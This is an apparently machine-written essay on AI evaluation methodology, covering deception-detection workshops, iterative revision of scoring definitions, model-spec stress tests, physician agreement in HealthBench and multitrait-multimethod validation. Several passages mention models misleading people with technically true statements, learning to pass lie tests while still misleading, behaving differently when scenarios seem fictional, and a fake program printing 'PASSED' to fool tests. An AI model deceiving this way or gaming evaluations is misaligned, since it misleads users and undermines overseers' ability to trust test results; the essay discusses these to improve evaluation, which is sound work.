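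### When a test for lying is enough

In February 2026, roughly 25 researchers met at a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, to discuss how to evaluate methods for detecting deception. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) lists five principles the participants considered essential. One is to specify the target, such as deceptive intent, statements the model knows are false, or contradictions between a prompt and a response. Another is to explain how the researchers know whether a model is lying.

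A test can have high agreement between scorers and still fail the second requirement. Gupta and colleagues examined another test, DeceptionBench, which had a reported 97.1% agreement with people, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide what was true. The workshop's participants classed it as desirable, but not essential, to document what a method measures and where it is an imperfect substitute for the target. They considered this very useful and very difficult. Without that documentation, readers can't tell how much a low lie rate reveals about deception.

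A test for lying is a good substitute for a test for deception when the claims are explicit and checkable, the evaluator can establish the model's belief separately, and the worry is that people will receive false statements. These conditions hold for the heat pump company and for a newspaper that wants to know whether a model will invent statistics on request. Neither has to determine whether the model was playing a role, because their customers and readers would be misinformed either way.

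The same test falsely reassures a developer who treats a low lie rate as evidence that a model does not deceive, because the model may have been evasive or may have misled people with true statements. If the developer then trains the model to avoid the lies that the test detects, the score will improve even if the model learns to mislead with true statements such as "only 2% fail in the first month". If the model treats the scenarios as fiction, its lie rate, whether high or low, does not reliably predict how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

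Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead define deception by its effect, as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate about some known fact. In the heat pump example, researchers could ask customers before and after the conversation what share of pumps they expect to fail in the first year. The reply about the first month would count as deceptive if it regularly lowered their estimates further below the known rate of 12%, and researchers would not have to establish what the model believed. But a model that had misread the report would also count as deceptive. The company might accept that, since it wants to prevent both mistakes and deliberate deception. A developer who wants to know whether a model is pursuing aims of its own would still need evidence about why it gave the answer.

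## Does revising a definition again and again bring precision and coverage together?

Evaluators can't foresee every case that a definition will have to settle, but they can amend the definition when scoring turns up a case it handles badly. If each amendment removes an ambiguity or adds something the definition had left out, precision and coverage should both improve. A full cycle of revision goes like this:

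1. Draft a definition and instructions for scoring.
2. Have at least two scorers apply them independently to a sample of outputs.
3. Collect the outputs on which the scorers disagree, and those on which they agree but the score looks wrong.
4. Amend the definition to settle those cases.
5. Repeat with a new sample until few cases need an amendment.
6. Freeze the definition under a version number.
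7. Test the frozen definition on fresh cases that played no part in the revisions.

Suppose evaluators define a model's reasoning as faithful if it "acknowledges" a hint. Their scorers disagree about a response that mentions a professor's suggested answer but claims to have reached that answer through chemistry. The evaluators make the definition more precise by requiring the reasoning to present the hint as a reason for the answer. In the next round, both scorers mark a response unfaithful even though it warned that an answer key was visible. Anyone watching for leaked answer keys would want to know about that warning, so the evaluators extend the definition's coverage by adding a second label for reasoning that only mentions a hint.

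Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave an early description of this cycle in *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024). It tells newcomers to "Just measure something and iterate". They pick a property, play with a model to find simple ways of measuring it, formalise the procedure, look for its weaknesses and refine it until the evaluation is "sound and usable". The process has no step for freezing the definition or testing it on fresh cases, and no rule for deciding when an evaluation is sound. The guide also advises benchmark designers to interact with the model as little as possible, to avoid fitting the benchmark to that model's habits. This is hard to combine with playing with a model to find ways of measuring the property.

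### How thermometers corrected the senses

The strongest precedent for the cycle is the history of temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have tested the first thermometers without a better thermometer to compare them with. His answer is "epistemic iteration", in which investigators start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it, according to the introduction to his interview on The HPS Podcast.

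The earliest instruments for comparing temperatures, called thermoscopes, had no numbers. Air or liquid in a tube expanded when it got hotter, and people trusted the instrument because its level rose when things felt hotter. They then used it to overrule their sense of touch. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows one level. The thermoscope only had to match touch in most ordinary cases to be trusted, so people could use it to find errors of touch in the rest.

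To add numbers, experimenters marked the levels at which water froze and boiled, then divided the distance between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids gave different answers. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce a comparison from Chang's book, with readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
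| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, experimenters would have to plot each liquid's expansion against the true temperature, which they could learn only from a thermometer they already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied the construction of each kind and checked whether the readings still matched. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different types of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers gave nearly the same readings whatever the density of the air inside, so Regnault preferred them. The NYU notes describe how William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a concept of temperature that didn't depend on any physical thermometer. He derived one from the theory of heat engines,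 and he and James Joule could then calculate small corrections to air thermometer readings.

Chang counts such changes as progress, not drift, when the new stage keeps most of what the earlier one established and improves on qualities that investigators already valued, such as consistency, precision and range. The new stage may add detail to the earlier one or correct it. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* draws on his account to recommend measuring the same thing in several ways and trusting the methods that agree. Regnault's test was a weaker version of this because it compared thermometers of one kind, which can all share the same error. Han and Kim's model judges likewise came to agree more with each other without detectably moving closer to human experts.

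Thermometry left out part of what people meant by "hot" and "cold". On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Physicists can explain the difference by how fast each material conducts heat away from the hand, so they lost little by leaving the sensation out of the definition. Evaluators can't similarly recover readability from test results, and they can't assume that code quality is a single quantity on which better instruments will converge. Developers can also train a model to score well on a new definition, whereas temperature stays the same however people measure it.

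### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people begin this cycle with a tool called EvalGen. A language model suggests criteria, and the user edits them and marks some outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen writes several automatic checks, which may be short programs or instructions to a model judge, and keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

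Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out and described up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift": people need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. It happened even to participants who had graded some outputs before choosing criteria.

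Adding a criterion for a newly noticed fault extends coverage, but reinterpreting an old criterion may not improve the definition. Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often the model failed this test, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was stricter than they intended, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. There was no independent standard for telling which explanation was right.

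More revisions would not have resolved another disagreement. All nine participants wanted a rule against entities with hashtags, but one wanted "#Nike" in a tweet to produce no entity at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hashtag symbol. No single rule could satisfy both. EvalGen gave them the same program, which searched for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well the final checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. In a separate test on 100 product descriptions, four checks based on criteria chosen by people caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good descriptions. On a second dataset, of medical conversations, human input reduced the number of checks from five to three, but the smaller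 set did not catch more bad outputs.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They suspect that criteria may never settle completely, and compare evaluators to courts, which keep meeting new cases. A study of nine people in one short session can't establish that criteria never settle. Only three reopened the tool to revise their criteria, and people who needed the results for their own work might have reached stable criteria after a few hours. Later researchers compared criteria that experts, lay users and language models wrote before and after seeing outputs. They also found that criteria changed, but the criteria written after seeing outputs showed some convergence.

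### Searching a specification for faults

AI developers define good behaviour for their models in long documents called model specifications. Other models often judge whether responses comply, so an ambiguous sentence can lead to inconsistent scores. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated difficult cases in bulk to find such sentences faster than by waiting for users to run into them.

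The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A model judge scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

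Zhang and colleagues then used three model judges to check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that could pass.

The 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail. The judges' agreement was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more scorers. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed verdicts and found that most of the disputes came from different readings of the specification. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The OpenAI model o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained no false statements, while Claude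 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out well-established science. As in the heat pump dispute, the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate a rule about truth.

The tests also uncovered gaps in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to get protection, while others only refused. The judges passed all the answers because the specification did not distinguish refusals that offered help from those that did not.

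Disagreement between models is an indirect sign of a faulty specification. Models may differ because of their training, and they may all resolve a contradiction in the same way, which leaves no disagreement to find. For these reasons, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examined the text itself. They divided the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition P and a required behaviour Q. Two rules with equal authority are inconsistent if there is a situation s such that:

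P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response can satisfy both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s).

The definition also accounts for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. Claude Opus 5 checked groups of related rules. To report an inconsistency, it had to describe a situation, explain why both rules applied, and argue that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five, at $11.12 per confirmed case. When the researchers asked the same model to find inconsistencies without these arguments, it reported 221, of which three were valid.

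In one confirmed case, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that will go directly into another program. One rule requires the model to return only the translation, and another requires it to point out false premises. A second confirmed case is less convincing. After describing conduct that endangered her child, a user writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits the model to be polite to protect people's self-image, and the other forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter her breaks neither rule, because the first permits politeness but does not require it. The wording may still need attention, but the case does not seem to meet the researchers' own definition.

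In a summary of their work, Zhang and colleagues reported thousands of contradictions and ambiguities, far more than the five contradictions that Xie and colleagues confirmed. The larger figure counts requests, many of which may expose the same conflict between two rules, and it includes cases of ambiguous wording. The smaller one counts only contradictions between rules of equal authority, in a later version of the document. The number of rules also depends on who counts them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, which tests models against the specifications but doesn't evaluate the text itself, divides OpenAI's specification into 197 parts.

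OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them. The remaining steps of the cycle would be to rewrite the rules and check whether judges agree more often on new cases and still reach the verdicts the developers intended.

### Guarding against bad revisions

Evaluators who are free to change a definition can keep changing it until they get the result they want. A company whose model writes unreadable code might decide that readability is a matter of taste and drop it from the definition. Honest evaluators can also mistake chance for improvement. Suppose two scorers agree on 75% of cases, and the evaluators try 20 new wordings that make no real difference. If they test each wording on 100 cases, chance will typically move the agreement rate about four points up or down. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 wordings will reach about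 83%, then fall back to about 75% on fresh cases.

The final test on fresh cases protects against this kind of self-deception. Evaluators can make deliberate fitting harder by hiding which system produced each output from the people who amend the definition, and by recording the reason for each amendment before they calculate new scores. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, recommends publishing the problem that led to each change. Its own scoring criteria went from 14 dimensions to 8 in version 2.2. Readers who know the reasons can judge whether a dimension was removed because it duplicated another or because it gave unwelcome scores.

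Revision also makes it harder to compare scores over time. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rank 16 values when asked directly with how their choices in dilemmas rank them. When the models had to choose one option every time, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the direct questions also allowed "equal preference" and "depends". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because the models so often declined to choose. If evaluators had added those answers to only the direct questions between two annual reports, readers might have thought that Llama's choices had come to match its stated values more closely.

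To keep scores comparable, evaluators can save each model's outputs and score them under both the old and new definitions. If a model scores 60 under the old definition and 52 under the new one, the eight-point difference comes from the change in definition. The difference may vary between models, so evaluators need to make this comparison for each one.

Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026), in *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, kept the tests fixed while the agents' written instructions varied. For each of two business tasks, they used one set of checks across two versions of the instructions, three models and two kinds of agent software. The checks looked up the expected figures at each run, so new data did not require new tests. They found six older checks in one saved result and removed them so that every score for that task used the same 80 checks.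 They haven't yet shown that the tests remain usable as the surrounding software changes over months or years.

If evaluators revise a definition only in response to current outputs, it may fit current systems too closely. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered problems that one of its own models often failed, and a later model might expose different faults. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) recommends deriving criteria from what a claimed ability implies. If a company claims that its model learns by itself, evaluators could work out what such learning requires before they look at any outputs. The paper acknowledges that this method needs a claim about how the system works, not just what it does, and a theory from which to derive requirements. For most everyday properties, such as good code, evaluators have neither.

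For those properties, evaluators can write outputs that meet the definition but defeat its purpose, like the fake program that prints "PASSED". They can also include outputs from systems with different designs and reconsider the definition when a new kind of system appears. Waismann's argument about open texture implies that none of this guarantees they will think of the right cases.

Evaluators also need to decide in advance when they will stop. Xie and colleagues went through their groups of rules five times, and the number of new candidates had levelled off by the last pass, though a sixth might have found more. One rule is to freeze the definition once a fresh random sample of a set size produces no amendments. If a share p of all cases would require an amendment, the chance that n cases produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 cases, this is below 5% whenever p is more than about 3%. A clean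 sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 3% of similar cases would require a change, and a clean sample of 300 lowers the limit to about 1%. The evidence is weaker if evaluators keep drawing samples until one happens to be clean.

Some definitions will never pass such a test because the same disagreement returns after every amendment. When this happens, the scorers may want different things, like the two people who disagreed about "#Nike". The evaluators can publish two measures under different names, or choose one definition and state which purpose it serves.

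## What does expert review add, and how far do experts agree?

When evaluators can't agree on a definition, they often ask subject experts. Experts can say which facets belong to the property, check whether the test items cover those facets, or score the outputs. These jobs need different knowledge. A programmer who maintains a large project can explain why readability matters without knowing whether a set of tests measures it. Someone who uses the program every day but never reads its code may be a better judge of whether a change fixed a problem.

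Experts may choose what a benchmark measures, approve a list that someone else wrote, or mark the answers, and they agree more on some of these jobs than on others. A reader who learns only that "experts reviewed" a benchmark doesn't know which of these they did.

### Checking items and finding missing facets

In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to check the items on a test for job applicants. Each member of a panel who knows the job rates every item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of the N panellists call an item essential, its content validity ratio is:

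CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If 8 out of 10 do, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. Evaluators can drop items with low ratios.

Small panels can produce high ratios by luck. If ten panellists chose their answers by tossing coins, at least eight would call a given item essential about 5.5% of the time, so five or six out of 100 worthless items would reach a ratio of 0.6. The ratio also covers only the items on the list. A panel could call every test in a coding benchmark essential even though none of them measures readability. To find missing facets, someone has to ask the experts what the property includes, preferably before they see any items.

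The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963, is one way to ask experts for their judgments. A coordinator puts the same questions to each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can then revise their answers, and the coordinator repeats the process for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior expert to sway the others by rank, and the summary lets an expert who has noticed a neglected facet try to persuade the rest. But some experts may move towards the majority only because it is the majority, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than agreement in the first.

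*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) adapts both ideas to written criteria for scoring AI outputs, with five "expert personas" in place of a human panel. The personas independently propose what a good response should achieve, and the method merges their proposals into a weighted list of objectives. Each persona then rates, from 0 to 3, how well every criterion fits every objective, which exposes criteria that serve no purpose. The method also includes decoys, such as vague statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring subject, to check that the personas don't approve of everything. Personas are much cheaper than human experts, but if the same model plays all five, they will probably overlook the same things.

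### How physicians wrote HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer questions about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties took part. A language model generated most of the conversations, and the physicians then wrote separate scoring criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, counts 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

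A criterion might require the response to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. A model judge, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets, and the response's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

The physicians could see the conversation, so they could write precise criteria without defining good medical advice in general. Broad coverage then requires many conversations and criteria, which is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, calls cost the fundamental limitation of having experts write the criteria. Even adapting existing criteria takes time. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft Japanese versions of 80 HealthBench conversations and their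 criteria for physicians to correct, and still budgeted an hour of physicians' time for each conversation.

### How far the physicians agree

HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations and were validated by several physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether responses met these criteria. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

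The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. These figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is well above chance but far from full agreement.

HealthBench's developers reported that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1. These figures are lower than the 77.5% raw agreement, apparently because they are macro F1 scores, which give the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met". A model judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still reach its verdicts for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that a clinician and a model judge had both called incomplete, and found that the two fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6%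 of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the model judge's criticism was that the answer did not mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was judging and 15.8% to which criterion applied. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. They couldn't separate these two causes because no physician judged the same case twice. Chance could account for a large share, since in a breast biopsy study they cite, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

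Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked details, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when none of them knows the answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that evaluators could reduce disagreement by filling in details missing from the conversations. But real patients leave details out, and a good doctor asks for them. HealthBench tests whether models do the same, and the physicians disagreed most (30.0%) about the criteria for this behaviour. Complete conversations would be easier to score but would no longer test whether models ask for missing details. Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis also doesn't appear to adjust for which criteria applied to the ambiguous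 conversations, and the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians independently judged whether responses met the Japanese criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. When they reviewed the criteria instead of the responses, they agreed on 93.7%, but kappa was close to zero because they nearly always answered "no issue". At least one reviewer flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria, and the published percentages imply that both gave the same rating to only one of those 65. The team changed 74 criteria after this stage, so it evidently took many of the flags seriously. If two reviewers notice almost entirely different faults, a third would probably find more.

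Experts in other fields sometimes agree much more closely. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, two tutors scored texts against written criteria with an alpha of at least 0.80 on every criterion. Both worked at the same university tutoring centre and had used such criteria for years, so they may have learned to apply them in the same way. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses 184 criteria that clinicians wrote, but relies on one expert verdict for each and reports no agreement statistics, so readers can't tell how closely experts would agree.

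### What expert-written criteria miss

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether HealthBench's criteria catch medical errors. They took a model's response, had another model insert one error without seeing the criteria, and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. With ties counted as half a win, the original response beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

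A criterion can catch a wrong dose only if its author expected the response to mention that drug and wrote down the right amount. Criteria written for a particular question separated the two versions better than generic ones (0.61 versus 0.54), but nobody can write one for every possible mistake. Farrow and colleagues call this a trade-off between coverage and specificity. They also added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted. The one for fabricated evidence caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but the judge often flagged real studies as fake, especially recent ones.

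Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked whether the inserted errors mattered. In 80.3% of their reviews, they thought the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. Two people reviewed each of 117 errors and agreed on 69.2%, barely more than they would by chance, given that most answers were yes. Much of the disagreement concerned errors such as overconfidence, which may mislead a patient without changing the treatment. The reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses were serious, yet the criteria were especially poor at catching them. The experiment shows what the criteria can miss, but not how often they miss real errors, since models may not make the inserted errors in practice.

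Some criteria were faulty. Several physicians could write criteria for the same conversation, and these were not always reconciled. Hisada and colleagues found a response that would both gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice to stop taking a medicine. Other criteria made sense in only one country. In a conversation about chest pain, the translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. A response from Claude Opus 5.5 that gave the Japanese number scored 0.51 under those criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones. Still, the ranking of 18 models hardly changed between the two versions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. Faulty criteria may therefore have little effect on a comparison of models even when they produce the wrong score for a particular response.

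*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned points without explaining their priorities or linking the criteria to medical evidence. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the criteria of a separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 criteria that concerned clinical matters and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the comparison, and the paper lowers its estimate of the supported share from 89% to 86% to allow for errors. These results are partly reassuring, although this kind of check can't identify missing criteria.

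### One reading or each rater's own view

Evaluators can often raise agreement by writing fuller guidelines, but they have to decide whether they want agreement. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines set out one reading that every rater tries to apply, from descriptive annotation, in which raters record their own views.

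They asked 60 people, in three groups of 20, to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, apparently because raters filled its gaps with their own opinions. The detailed guidelines worked, but raters who follow them consistently will still miss any kind of hatred the guidelines leave out.

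Descriptive annotation can cover many views of the property, but it needs many more raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected views on toxicity from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. With two or three raters per post, evaluators can't tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. Reducing the answers to a majority vote also discards the minority views they collected.

Whether raters should apply a set policy or give their own views depends on what the labels are for. A social media company needs raters to apply its content policy, while a researcher studying how groups differ needs the raters' own views. Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose, because the labels then represent neither a policy nor a survey of opinion.

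HealthBench's physicians applied written criteria, but many of these call for judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria, and the models labelled 70% as mainly evaluative rather than factual or procedural. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and the length of the criteria and responses together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians did not judge the same cases with and without detailed guidelines, so we can't tell whether guidelines would help them as much as they helped the people who labelled Twitter posts.

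### Who counts as an expert?

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that decisions about what to evaluate and what counts as good performance depend partly on values. If so, technical knowledge alone doesn't qualify someone to make them. For example, knowing which doses are dangerous gives a physician no special authority on how much risk a patient should accept.

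Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to debate the definition separately from the instrument, so that users, policymakers and members of marginalised communities can take part. Anyone can also judge face validity, which is whether a definition or measurement looks reasonable. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and need support from other evidence. They argue for wider participation without experimental evidence, and inviting comments doesn't guarantee that the definition will change.

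Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, start with the people who will deploy, use or be affected by a system. Their process has three main activities:

1. Collect concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents.
2. Group the concerns and turn them into defined properties.
3. Work out how the system could affect each property and what evidence would show it.

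The result is a "Context Brief", which records the properties, possible indicators, the decisions that depend on the evaluation, and what remains uncertain.

Holmes and colleagues give the example of a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use AI to rank job applicants. They turn a manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework into the property "productivity", and a concern about staff losing skills into "over-reliance". A benchmark of the model's accuracy would not measure either property, because both depend on how staff use the rankings. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models can summarise documents and propose topics, but that evaluators usually have to talk to people to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure.

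The example shows how to run the process, but not that it leads to better decisions. "Productivity" still needs a precise definition, since a tool could fill posts faster while choosing worse staff. The choice of participants also matters. In the example, evaluators interview HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders to set the evaluation's purpose, but a rejected applicant might care less about productivity than about whether anyone read her application.

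### Does consensus hide legitimate disagreement?

A single figure can hide opposite views in two groups. Suppose five maintainers and five users rate whether readability is essential to code quality. If all the maintainers say yes and all the users say no, the content validity ratio is 0, and the evaluators may drop readability. The ratio would also be 0 if three maintainers and two users said yes. Calculating it separately for each group would show the difference, because unanimous maintainers and users would have ratios of 1 and −1.

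Reviewers can also agree because they fill in the same form. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that giving model judges the same names for the dimensions of quality, with no further guidance, more than doubled their agreement. Human experts may respond differently, but a form with boxes only for accuracy and completeness gives them little chance to disagree about anything else.

A majority vote conceals more for some properties than for others. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which raters who were not Black were more likely to label African American English as toxic. If most raters are not Black, the majority verdict will hide a consistent difference between groups. HealthBench shows less sign of differences between groups. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 26 specialties in pairs and found no pair with clearly different rates of disagreement. But they also found that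 differences in how individual physicians treat particular criteria seem to account for about 8% of the variation in verdicts, over three times as much as general strictness. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect settled differences in how physicians read a criterion. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed there was no majority to show which view was unusual.

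Evaluators can investigate such disagreements if they keep each expert's verdict. They can ask the experts for their reasons, supply any missing information and have them score the case again. If the experts now agree, they probably disagreed before because they had different information. Evaluators can also show each expert the same case some weeks later. If the experts contradict their own earlier verdicts, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more verdicts will reduce it. If they repeat their verdicts and still disagree with each other, they probably differ in judgement, and averaging will hide that.

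## Do several measures of one property do better than one?

Evaluators who can't settle on one definition or one kind of scorer can measure a property in several ways. For code quality, they might run tests, ask maintainers to rate the code and have a model grade it. If the results agree, the evaluators have more reason to trust them, provided the methods don't all have the same flaws.

### Checking two properties with two methods

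*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check for shared mistakes. It starts from the observation that every score reflects the method as well as the property. In 1920, for example, Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. The two are unlikely to be so closely connected, so the raters probably gave teachers they liked high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone with only the intelligence ratings could not have noticed it.

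Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two properties by at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They looked for four things:

1. Scores for the same property from different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more strongly than scores for different properties from different methods.
3. They also correlate more strongly than scores for different properties from the same method.
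4. The properties show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods produce the scores.

Meeting the first condition is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity.

Suppose maintainers and a model judge each score 200 code changes for readability and correctness. These four sets of scores have six correlations between them. The table gives two invented sets of results:

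| Scores compared | Passing case | Failing case |
|---|---|---|
| Readability: judge and maintainers | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correctness: judge and maintainers | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Judge's readability and judge's correctness | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Maintainers' readability and maintainers' correctness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Judge's readability and maintainers' correctness | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Judge's correctness and maintainers' readability | 0.25 | 0.27 |

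In the passing case, the judge's scores for each property correlate with the maintainers' scores for the same property (0.60 and 0.55) more strongly than either rater's scores for the two properties correlate with each other (0.35 and 0.30). The fourth condition doesn't apply because two properties form only one pair, which leaves no pattern to compare.

In the failing case, the judge's readability scores correlate almost as strongly with the maintainers' correctness scores (0.28) as with their readability scores (0.30). The judge's own two scores correlate at 0.80, probably because the judge formed a general impression of each change and scored both properties from it. If the reason were instead that readable code is correct more often, the correlation between the two properties should also be high when one score comes from the judge and the other from the maintainers. Evaluators who calculated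 only the 0.30 might have reported moderate agreement about readability.

Low correlations can also come from random error. If two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation can't exceed the square root of 0.90 × 0.40, which is 0.60, even if both measure the same property. Herbert Marsh and colleagues have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the properties would correlate without such error. Testing only systems of similar ability also lowers correlations, so two good coding benchmarks may seem to disagree if researchers run them only on the leading models, whose scores are close together.

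### What the early matrices showed

Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske gathered from published research failed. In a study from the 1930s, children's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the method typically accounted for more of the variation in scores than the property did.

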